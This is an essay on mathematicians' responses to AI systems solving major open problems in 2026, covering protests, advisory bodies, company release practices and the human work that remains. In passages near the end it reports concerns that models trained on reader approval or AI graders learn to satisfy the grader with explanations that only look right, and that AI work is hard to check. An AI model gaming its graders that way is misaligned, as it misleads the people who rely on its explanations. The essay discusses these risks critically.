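More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed the Fields medallists' September declaration against the AI companies' approach to mathematics, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026). This gives a rough idea of how many were at least worried, but not of how many felt grief, since people can sign a criticism of OpenAI without grieving, or grieve without signing. The same article says that the Association for Human Mathematics, a new group that wants to protect mathematics as a human activity, has over 1,000 members who all promise to do research without AI. But Kevin Buzzard, who has talked to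 members, says they commit to not publishing AI-generated work, and that giving up AI altogether is optional. The number of mathematicians who have renounced AI is therefore probably smaller than the membership.

The best evidence from before the release points the other way. At the July congress in Philadelphia, a reporter for Understanding AI talked to more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. This sample is small too, and it is hard to compare with the October one because the reporter asked about expectations, while the bloggers asked for first reactions to the release. Even in July the optimism wasn't universal. Jeremy Avigad said that people early in their careers were generally more anxious, and Jacob Tsimerman was "quite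 confident" that AI would very soon far surpass professional mathematicians at their current work.

Past experience supported the optimists. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician, had written in 2014 that computers keep taking over parts of mathematics while people move on to something harder, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". People can keep doing this only while there are harder problems that computers can't solve. In July AI had solved a few famous problems in different fields, and specialists could move on to other problems. Eleven weeks later Wu opened OpenAI's list at the section on group theory, his own field, and found almost all of the field's major open problems there.

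Wu had expected such a day to come about a year later. One of the solved problems concerned Thompson's group F, and he had tried many times to solve it with ChatGPT and failed. He guessed that he hadn't had the newest model or enough computing power. Other mathematicians were probably misled in the same way. In July they judged AI largely by the tools they could use, which were good at searching the literature and filling gaps in proofs, but the company had stronger models that they couldn't try. They weren't foolish to be optimistic, but some of their optimism rested on out-of-date evidence.

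The mood had begun to change before October. In August OpenAI's Astra proved that there is a nonsofic group, meaning an infinite group that no shuffling of finite sets can closely approximate. Specialists had believed for about 15 years that such a group exists but couldn't prove it. Tasmin Chu learned the news from a friend's text message, and wrote in *Mathematicians need to act* that she was shocked at first and then angry. After the Navier-Stokes announcement in September, the French Fields medallist Cédric Villani spoke of an atmosphere like the end of history. Hindustan Times reports that the companies had also lost the trust of some mathematicians who once embraced AI as a very powerful calculator.

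### The people who were excited

"Are you kidding me?" Alex Kontorovich wrote about the quasi-Riemann result, in a post that thezvi reproduces. He had thought that someone might one day slightly widen the known zero-free region, which would itself have been a massive breakthrough. He said a human who proved the quasi-Riemann result would instantly win a Fields Medal. Santens had considered the result "complete science fiction".

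Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also values the new results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) predicted that if mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all 372 papers, they would use them to do many new things, some of practical value. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release and stated that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that its members speak only for themselves, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove those bizarre identities. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to keep pressing the companies to behave better.

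Buzzard had more reason than most to feel robbed. He had been leading a project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and in early September he announced on his blog that Anthropic had beaten him to it. Yet four weeks later, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he wrote that he still wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. He sorted his unhappy colleagues by the stages of grief and found many examples of denial, anger, bargaining and depression. Under depression he mentioned a postdoc who was thinking of leaving research, and a PhD student who wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT proved, at the first attempt, a lemma the student had been stuck on. Buzzard published this five days before the October release, so part of the profession was already miserable when the worst news came.

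Matt Baker, another mathematician who blogs, called AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career. He had used it to prove new theorems, put them into Lean and write software, but he worried about how to protect what matters before it is irreversibly destroyed. András Juhász of Oxford admitted that he, like many of his colleagues, feared for his job, but in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) he argued against confusing this fear with the aims of research. He wrote that people should preserve their ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

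Baker's phrase about his career suggests that established people find it easier to be excited. That is only part of the explanation, since Duminil-Copin, Strogatz and Valette are all established. It may matter more whether people had organised their lives around the problem that was solved. Hardly anyone expected to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in the next few years, so its proof disrupted few plans and number theorists could marvel at it. Zaremsky's group, however, could see the end of its project. Wu's reaction also fits this explanation. He greeted most of the list with disbelief, but noted with some relief that at least the Whitehead conjecture was still open.

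Feelings also changed with time. In a November news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Strogatz called the Riemann hypothesis "the Mount Olympus" and spoke admiringly of "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". He thought that Levent Alpöge had been central in telling Claude which ideas to explore, whereas OpenAI's model had solved most of its October problems from one standard prompt. Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Duminil-Copin also recovered quickly. He told the Guardian that people naturally cry when their house is completely destroyed, but that they can build another just as beautiful.

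## Is the threat AI itself or the way companies use it?

*Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) reports that the audience at the Royal Society meeting burst into applause when someone accused the AI companies of acting in bad faith. Others complained that the companies use proofs as trophies and leave mathematicians to work out what they mean. One speaker compared OpenAI's October papers to the undigested notebooks of a mathematical genius. Timothy Gowers raised a different concern, asking, "What should we do if AI no longer needs mathematicians?" Better conduct by the companies would address the complaints but leave Gowers's question unanswered.

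### Something to sell

Nestor Guillen and Hugo Duminil-Copin blamed the companies when they spoke to the Guardian in late November. Guillen said that AI companies damage professions and promote a story of replacement because it raises their value. Duminil-Copin said that the companies have a product to sell, so they want to show that they can replace mathematicians.

Michael Harris of Columbia University had made a similar charge in June. He told the news agency AFP that the main AI labs were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Anthropic was then moving towards a stock market listing, and observers expected OpenAI to follow. Harris co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, in which more than 150 professors warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's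 mathematical abilities. That warning now looks mistaken because the abilities turned out to be real, but Harris's point about money is still valid. A company looking for investors has good reason to solve famous problems quickly, whether or not mathematicians benefit.

But we can't tell from a commercial motive how much of the damage comes from the companies' behaviour. If a charity had published the same papers overnight, Tristan Humbert would still have had to rewrite his research plan.

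### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, a group of Fields medallists declared that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The text lists 25 names, from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in July. Some reports give the number of medallists as 26.

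The medallists argue, much as Tao did in July, that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then turned into textbook material. The companies treat problems as benchmarks, so they stop once they have an answer. The medallists fear that a growing mass of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing the people whose work they used.

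The medallists' criticism is mostly about how companies behave. They accept that AI could improve mathematical understanding, and say that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it. But one of their arguments would apply whoever controlled it. They say that in many professions, years of training have produced both answers and people who can ask new questions, but AI can increasingly produce the answers without the training.

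Tao changed his mind about the companies. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, but two days before the declaration he wrote that the situation had become markedly worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, but in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) he objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He says some mathematicians seek understanding above all, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. His objection makes the technology itself look more threatening, because people who love solving problems have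 something to lose even if every company behaves perfectly. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its best public models, but says the company has never paid him.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found the declaration naive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replied "Well, of course" to the claim that corporations have different goals from mathematicians. Like David Bessis, he blamed the way the profession rewards people, and he thought the medallists should have used their influence to change it.

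Timothy Nguyen, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, gave the other response. He pointed out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem with rich rewards, and that nobody regrets having satellite navigation instead. But satellites give sailors the position they wanted, and a bare answer doesn't explain why a theorem is true, which is what the medallists want to know. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and thinks machine-made proofs will push people to decide what is worth understanding.

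### "Mathematicians did not ask for this"

The Association for Human Mathematics takes a harder line. Howlett's article shows that it already existed in September, and that its founders had started work before the Navier-Stokes announcement, although *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, a French report, says it was founded in response to discoveries such as the October release.

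Two days after the October release, the Association complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work and called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power. It rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, according to The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. OpenAI needed no permission to work on published problems, but the complaint about scholarship is stronger, because mathematicians who publish a major result normally understand it, answer questions about it and take responsibility for errors, which nobody could do for 722 manuscripts in one night.

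The Association's objections also go beyond OpenAI. According to La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI*, the Association accuses technology companies on its website of using mathematics to advertise their products, but adds that automated production and consumption of mathematics undermine the foundations of the subject. Its members differ over how strictly to avoid AI. Self-described "vegetarians" refuse to work with AI companies or to use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books, while "vegans" give up AI in research altogether. Sam Raskin of Yale University chose the vegetarian pledge because he was unsure about occasional use for simple tasks.

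### Advice that OpenAI partly followed

The Association based part of its case on the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. The group's nine members include Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. They take no payment and have no power over any company. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and gives it technical and legal support, but the recommendations are the group's own.

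On 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians replied to a survey, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The document first discusses the practice of testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. "We do not endorse this practice," the members wrote, and they asked the companies to stop. The rest of the document gives advice for companies that continue. OpenAI published its papers a week later and explained the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

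| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No more tests of advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue them |
| Readable papers that cite earlier ideas | Promised better writing and citations in future releases |
| A scholarly repository outside any AI lab's control | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
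| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs of many results and said it would add more |
| A count of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Money to help people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Revue21 overstates the case when it describes OpenAI as deaf to AGMAI's advice, since the company followed some of the advice on documentation. But OpenAI did reject the group's first request while citing the group's help. AGMAI responded that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step towards understanding them, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

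In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) admits that companies can ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the companies' conduct if they refused to explain how to do better. Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité told Revue21 that OpenAI had approached the members privately, that they belonged to no learned society, and that the International Mathematical Union should have handled the matter. He is wrong about the societies, since Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society and Ulrike Tillmann, another member, was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union when she endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June. But he is right that nobody elected the members to represent mathematicians to OpenAI.

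Other mathematicians also preferred talks to a boycott. A week before the Royal Society meeting, 32 people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. The resulting *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) recommends, among other things, lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians.

### OpenAI's reasons, and its rivals

OpenAI says it published the October results to extend human knowledge and help mathematicians make further progress. It defends its private tests by saying that it wants to give scientists its best models and must keep evaluating them on mathematics to develop better tools. This is a good reason to test models on hard mathematics, but not necessarily on problems that people are trying to solve. Companies could use problems that people have solved but not put online, as the First Proof project did, though these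 take expert work to assemble and can't show whether a model can solve problems that no person has solved.

Daily Maverick argues that if OpenAI hadn't solved these problems, Claude, Gemini, Grok or a Chinese model would have. There is good evidence for this. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster released AI-assisted work on related equations. Anthropic's models also produced the Jacobian counterexample in July and the Riemann proof in November.

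But companies can release their results in different ways. Days before OpenAI's release, Meta announced that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. The mathematicians had used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back results, because a rival may announce the same theorem first.

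### If OpenAI had released the results well

Which of the losses would mathematicians have avoided if OpenAI had published the same 372 groups of results with three months' notice, a readable explanation of each and open access to the model?

They would have avoided most of the problems with exposition. Specialists could have seen which steps mattered, and Roman Sauer would have found his favourite trick with a citation to his paper. AGMAI doubts that current models can write and cite as well as mathematicians do, so people would still have had to do some of this work, but OpenAI could have paid for it.

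Open access would also have ended much of the secrecy. Xiaolei Wu, who had repeatedly tried one of the problems with ChatGPT, could have found out what the stronger model was able to do. Infobae reports that mathematicians fear companies will control who can see future findings, perhaps by putting them behind a paywall.

Notice would have reduced the shock if it had included a list of the problems. OpenAI gave some warning on 21 September, when it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. But it didn't publish the solutions, so the announcement worried most people without helping them plan. With a full list, Humbert could have written his research plan around the solved problems from the start.

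However, a list would have shown rivals which problems were solvable, letting them skip most of the work, since OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for every one it solved. At an average of three hours each, all 372 would take about 1,100 hours of computing, which could be split among many computers. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up Navier-Stokes after word of his research had spread, and of copying his approach. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI denied having had any access to his work.

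So the loss of priority would have remained. A student two months from finishing a proof might have published it within the three months if no rival company joined in, but a student two years away would have had no chance. Open access would have made the competition worse, since anyone with an account could have tried the model on anyone else's problem.

The open problems would still have been solved. Matt Zaremsky's group would have read a clearer proof of the Boone-Higman conjecture but still lost the project, and Tasmin Chu would still have lost her years of thinking about percolation.

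A solved problem can still teach people something. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that something similar happens with every power, and later understood polynomials better because of it. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years before, but Gowers didn't know that. Teachers can keep using solved problems this way, but it is much harder for researchers, who usually know what has been solved in their field and get little credit for proving it again.

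Meta's release avoided many of the complaints about OpenAI's, but it still left mathematicians with five fewer open problems. People can absorb five results much more easily than 372, so a slower pace would help. A company can slow the pace while it alone has the model, but only by not attempting problems or by withholding finished proofs. AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which rules out withholding them.

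AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. Stopping would have kept the October problems open for longer, but only if every company had agreed. It wouldn't have protected Meta's five problems, which mathematicians solved with a publicly available model.

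## What did mathematicians say is left for humans to do?

Speakers at the Royal Society meeting considered "the continuing importance of human understanding", according to the Society's introduction to its summary, which Number 10 reprinted. The introduction doesn't specify what people would do, and it presents the summary as a range of views, so the phrase is not an official position. One speaker at the meeting compared OpenAI's October papers to a genius's undigested notebooks, implying that somebody has to digest them. But Timothy Gowers, also at the meeting, asked what to do if AI no longer needs mathematicians, which raised the possibility that this work will one day not need people.

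Mathematicians made most of the specific proposals outside the Royal Society meeting. They made some at a Stanford symposium in May, which The Stanford Daily covered. They made others to the Guardian in late November, and VietNamNet and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος retell its article.

| Task | Who proposed it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Turning AI proofs into explanations | Bryna Kra | Guardian, November |
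| Choosing questions and concepts | Several speakers | Stanford, May |
| Checking that formal definitions say what people meant | Leo de Moura, Kevin Buzzard | Stanford, May |
| Interpreting results in large teams | Jon Keating | Guardian, November |
| Carrying mathematics to other sciences, teachers and the public | Hugo Duminil-Copin | Guardian, November |
| Keeping AI's work intelligible and checkable | Nestor Guillen | Guardian, November |

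There are two reasons to leave a task to people. They may do it better than AI, but that reason lasts only until the models improve. Or the purpose of the task may be for a person to understand something, which remains true however much AI improves. For example, someone who wants to read Proust in French has to learn French, even if a program can translate every French novel.

### Tao's test for a proof

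Terence Tao introduced the term "proof digestion" at the Stanford symposium for simplifying a proof, explaining it to others, and connecting it with earlier work and future questions. In his talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, which circulates as an anonymous transcript, he divided the work on a problem into finding a proof, checking it and digesting it, and said that a checked proof nobody can explain is "only two-thirds of a proof".

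His test is whether someone can give a talk on the proof and take questions. The questions matter more than the talk because a speaker can memorise slides. An audience may ask which step was difficult, which technique dealt with it, how the argument relates to older papers and what it makes possible. Levent Alpöge would have struggled on 20 November, the day he announced the Riemann proof. In a footnote he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

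### Digesting one proof

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had solved problem 728 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. It was the first problem on the site that an AI system solved by itself and for which nobody could find an earlier solution. The proof was in Lean, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives its short argument in a readable form, which the paper's author extracted with ChatGPT's help.

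The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős asked whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! infinitely often when a + b exceeds n by at least a fixed multiple of log n. For example, if a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10, then a + b exceeds n by 2, and 5! × 7! divides 10! × 2! with quotient 12. Replacing 7 by 8 raises the excess to 3 but gives a quotient of 4.5, so the division is no longer exact.

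Anyone digesting the proof first has to check that it answers the right question. Read literally, the question has a worthless answer, because if a = n, the two products are identical whatever b is. The theorem Aristotle proved excludes this case by keeping a and b below a fixed fraction of n.

The next job is to find the step that determines the structure of the argument. Here that step is to set n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, so that k is the excess. The quotient becomes C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. In the example, m is 5 and k is 2, so the quotient is 252/21 = 12. The problem is now to find values of m for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

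A proof needs to name the standard tools it uses. In 1852 Ernst Kummer showed that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to 12 takes two carries, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice. A specialist who sees Kummer's name can skip the proof. AI-written proofs often leave out such names. At Stanford, Tao complained about a ten-page solution to another Erdős problem that GPT and the amateur Liam Price produced. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about sums over the primes. The solution proves the theorem without naming it, so a routine ingredient looks like the core of the argument.

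The main idea is to choose m so that doubling it causes many carries in base p for every small prime p. Primes larger than 2k don't restrict the choice of m. If such a prime p divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k, then the last digit of m in base p is more than p/2, so doubling m causes a carry there. For a smaller prime p, doubling a typical m causes carries at about half of its digits, while C(m + k, k) usually contains only a few factors of p because k is much smaller than m. A counting argument shows that some m works for all the small primes at once.

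Finally, someone has to relate the proof to earlier work. KoishiChan, a contributor who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI seemed to have solved, found none this time. But the proof's approach resembles older work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance on the divisors of C(2m, m).

Somebody can then give a talk on the proof and explain things that aren't in a Lean certificate. For example, if a listener asks why the excess is only a multiple of log n, the speaker can answer that it could probably be larger, since a typical m has carries to spare.

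### Who should write the explanations?

Bryna Kra wants people to turn AI proofs into explanations of the mechanism that makes a result true. In the Erdős example, ChatGPT did part of this work in January, and AI has since helped with harder cases. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves a theorem about combining three predictors by majority vote. The first author had found a long proof without AI, then language models explored alternatives, one of which led to a much shorter argument. The authors also reduced the proof to an outline and kept deleting hints from it to find out how little GPT-5.5 Pro needed to recover the main steps. This is a clever way to find which ideas a proof depends on, and no reader could do it alone, because a person who has seen the proof can't forget it between attempts.

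AI does less well at writing the final text. For *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, an October 2026 paper on neural networks, AI agents searched the literature, made conjectures, proved them and formalized selected results in Lean. Fresh agents then looked for simpler proofs of some of the statements without seeing the original proofs. This worked well enough to produce a paper, but when the authors asked for a readable account, the drafts stayed hard to read despite repeated instructions and revisions. The authors wrote the proof ideas largely by hand and used AI to find their way around the Lean theorems.

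*Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) is a similar case. In May, different members of the team independently used rather basic prompts to get AI models to find the main arguments. The proofs had gaps and were too technical. The team delayed publication to add what they call a "human layer", and found while doing so that several of the models' ideas had appeared in earlier papers.

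*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes one attempt to do without the human layer. A single language model writes an informal proof, marks it for correctness and then for clarity, and revises it until both marks are perfect. But the model is marking its own proof, so its marks for clarity are poor evidence that a person would learn anything from it. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which is about another proof-checking system, an AI agent drafted a paper and then reviewed it in the role of scientific peers. It found missing definitions and a misused assumption, and soon judged the paper worthy of publication. A human reviewer disagreed, and found logical flaws and a lack of generality that the agent had missed. The agent could fix these problems once someone pointed them out. The experiment dates from April, so current models may miss less.

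Someone at Stanford asked Tao whether companies could train models to digest proofs by rewarding them for explanations that people like. His short answer was no, because a model would learn to produce text that looks like an explanation but stresses the wrong things, and sometimes nobody knows for years which part of a paper mattered. The danger is real, but his answer is probably too pessimistic. A company could test readers on new problems after they read an explanation, and reward the model for how well they do. That would be slow and expensive, and it would miss ideas whose value appears only later, but it is closer to Tao's own test than a reader's approval is. By August, Tao himself expected AI to get considerably better at exposition if its other mathematical abilities improved.

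*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that explaining a formal proof automatically is much harder than creating one, because a good explanation depends on the mathematical context and the audience. But AI may have an advantage in adapting to the audience, because a chatbot can find out what one reader already knows and start from there, while a journal article has to serve all its readers with one text.

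According to Infobae, Tao told The Observer in October that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up problems that its models have solved. He objected that this lets the company choose who writes the paper. People often write better explanations than AI does, but that advantage may not last. Reading and understanding those explanations is more likely to remain a human job, since an explanation is useful only once somebody understands it.

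### Questions and concepts

According to The Stanford Daily, the Stanford symposium ended in a rough consensus that people still have to define the right concepts, understand why proofs work and decide which questions matter.

Producing questions is easy. Tao took more than 4,000 laws of algebra, such as the rule that a × b equals b × a, and asked for every pair whether the first law implies the second, which gave him 22 million questions. Volunteers settled them all within three months, about 95% with an older kind of automatic prover, though roughly 100 needed human ingenuity. Tao said at Stanford that the best AI models could now answer 99.9% of the questions. Few people would want to know most of the individual answers, but the project was worth doing because Tao wanted to test a new way of working.

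Some mathematicians expect judgment to become the scarce skill. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* defines it as the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that could change how people think about a whole area. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at MIT, also emphasise judgment and vision in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want mathematicians to explore and interpret what AI finds, repair the existing literature and look after a shared culture. Their essay is dated 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release.

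AI is already starting to do this kind of work. Some of the agents behind the neural-network paper were assigned to make conjectures, and others judged how useful the results were. Andrea Bertozzi of UCLA told the symposium that DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme to develop an AI co-author that proposes useful abstractions and proves things about them. Nobody at the symposium reported an AI-made concept that mathematicians had adopted. But new concepts take years to catch on even when people invent them, so this is only weak evidence that AI can't produce them.

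Predicting which questions will lead to new mathematics is different from deciding which ones people want answered. Events eventually show whether a prediction was right, and an AI system that has read most of the literature might become better at such predictions than any professor. But if it recommended a question that bored every mathematician, they could ignore it without making a mistake. Mathematicians will always be able to choose what they want to know, although choosing takes much less time than research and doesn't require a large profession.

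### Did the computer prove what people meant?

De Moura and Buzzard said at Stanford that somebody has to check the formal statements and definitions. James Maynard gave a similar warning about the Riemann proof in November, according to Off the Kuff.

How much work this takes depends on the theorem. Lean checks every step, so a strange definition used only inside a proof does no harm. People only have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means a few lines and the library's definition of the zeta function, however long the proof is. A reader has to confirm, for instance, that the statement excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which Riemann's conjecture doesn't cover.

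The classification of finite simple groups is a much bigger job. Its statement includes 26 exceptional groups, the largest with about 8 × 10^53 elements, and somebody has to check that the code defines each of them correctly.

AI now does much of the work around these checks. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports a post from 21 June about one of Tao's projects, which formalizes numerical estimates from number theory in Lean. A few weeks before the post, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean needed weeks to claim and finish a task. By the time of the post, AI was completing almost every task within hours. A model can also translate a formal statement back into English and compare it with the original paper, and it may soon catch more discrepancies than a tired specialist.

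Someone still has to say what the original problem meant. Erdős's factorial problem allowed a worthless answer until people decided which cases he had intended to exclude. An AI system will probably often guess the intended meaning correctly, but whether it is right depends on what mathematicians were trying to ask, so they still have the final say, even if they need to intervene less and less often.

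### Hundreds of people and one proof

Keating compared the work to particle physics because of its scale, with hundreds of researchers decoding a single proof. Mathematicians have already begun analyzing OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Keating told Hindustan Times that it uses many ideas people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

Mathematicians have some experience of large teams. Tao described about 15 Polymath projects, in which a dozen or more people at a time worked on a problem through blogs and wikis. The most famous began after Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Zhang hadn't tried to make the number small, and the group lowered it to 246 in about a year. In these projects, someone who needed a lemma from a distant field could usually find a person who recognised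 it. The projects faded because one person had to read and moderate hundreds of comments by hand, which was practically a full-time job.

Polymath suited the prime gaps problem unusually well because everyone could see the bound fall, people could improve one part without following the rest, and partial progress counted. Understanding is harder to divide. If a hundred people each understand a hundredth of a proof, there may be nobody who can give Tao's talk, so a team needs members who put the parts together.

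AI could do much of the moderating that wore out Polymath's organisers, and could explain each part of the proof to people working on other parts. It might also decode the whole proof faster than the team. The team's work would still have a purpose if its members wanted to understand the result, but it would then be more like a seminar than a particle accelerator experiment, where physicists try to find out something nobody knows.

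### Other sciences, classrooms and the public

Duminil-Copin sees a chance for mathematicians to return to sharing knowledge with scientists in other fields, teachers and the public, instead of racing to publish new results. They have always shared some of what they know, and with proofs so abundant they would have more to share.

AI is a strong competitor to mathematicians as a source of expert help. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, uses a chatbot to find theorems in unfamiliar areas, where he might once have asked a colleague. An engineer could do the same. Teaching looks safer, because a correct answer is worthless if the student has learned nothing. Students must still do the learning themselves, though an AI tutor might teach them well.

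Human teachers can still change what students have to think about. Tao gave the example of a Harvard class whose professor asked students to write a prompt that would help an AI model pass the final exam. Some wrote new test problems, some designed prompts and others judged the model's answers. With their best prompt, the model correctly answered about half of an exam from two years earlier. Tao thought the exercise was very educational for everyone involved, though he had no comparison with an ordinary class.

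The Fields medallists made a stronger claim for this kind of work in September. Their declaration, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, said that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and add them to the canon. This is true if an idea is alive only when people think with it, but the Riemann proof is already a counterexample if leading to new theorems is enough. Axiom Math used the proof's argument to prove a wider result nine days after Alpöge's announcement, while the experts were still trying to read the original.

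### Keeping AI checkable

Guillen fears that mathematicians will leave the field just when people need their skills to keep AI understandable and checkable. He compares AI proofs to newly discovered compounds that scientists are rushing to understand.

His task is more likely to last than most of the others, because people want a check that doesn't depend on the system being checked. The Isabelle agent and its simulated peers shared blind spots. Tao said at Stanford that AI graders can serve as an extra filter but not as the main line of defence, since models learn to satisfy the grader. In August he suggested that journals could use AI to turn away submissions with missing references or incoherent writing, as they use software to detect plagiarism, but he didn't think they could do without human referees.

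If AI becomes much better at mathematics than people, they may struggle to check its work. Lean offers a partial solution. Its core checker, a small program that people can read, confirmed a proof that no person could have read in full. The people who wrote the checker didn't need to be cleverer than Claude, but the checker needed a precise statement to check the proof against. Nobody has such a program for judging whether an explanation is honest, or whether a model of a power grid leaves out something that matters. People may still have to make those judgments, even if they can't make them well.

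### What nobody can outsource

If Jacob Tsimerman's forecast is right, people could lose every task they keep only because they do it better than AI. In July, the day after announcing he was joining OpenAI's safety team, he told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. He said he mostly wanted people to face up to this.

Many disagreed at the time. In August, Schneier on Security's essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. It limited this claim to the short term, which lasted only until OpenAI's release in October.

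The doubtful word in Tsimerman's forecast is "robustly". OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried for the October release. In the same month, AI agents could prove theorems about neural networks but could not write them up acceptably. These look like weaknesses that better models could overcome, and they give no reason to think that people will stay ahead for long at explaining, conjecturing or formalising. Tsimerman was also talking about what mathematicians do now, so he could be right even if they find something else to do.

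Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had told the Stanford symposium in May that people might outsource thinking in the next few years but could never outsource understanding. "You have to do the understanding for yourself," he said. He and Tsimerman can both be right, because however good AI becomes, a person who wants to know why a theorem is true still has to learn the reason themselves.

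For the same reason, Bubeck's remark proves less than mathematicians might hope. It would be equally true of chess, ancient Greek or repairing steam engines. It doesn't show that anybody will want to understand the new mathematics, that research depends on anyone understanding it, that society needs thousands of professionals for it, or even that people need human teachers to learn it.

Bubeck also assumes that people can hand over the thinking and keep the understanding. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, is less sure. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), he asks whether people who need "a translator at every step" ever truly understand mathematics. He enjoys discovering an idea for himself even if others already know it, and he noticed the difference in the few papers where he relied heavily on AI.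 He doesn't reject AI, and disclosed that ChatGPT helped him organise and draft the essay. His experience can't settle how much thinking a person needs to do to understand a proof. People have always been able to read and understand arguments they would never have found, but students who only read solutions tend to learn less than those who try the problems first.

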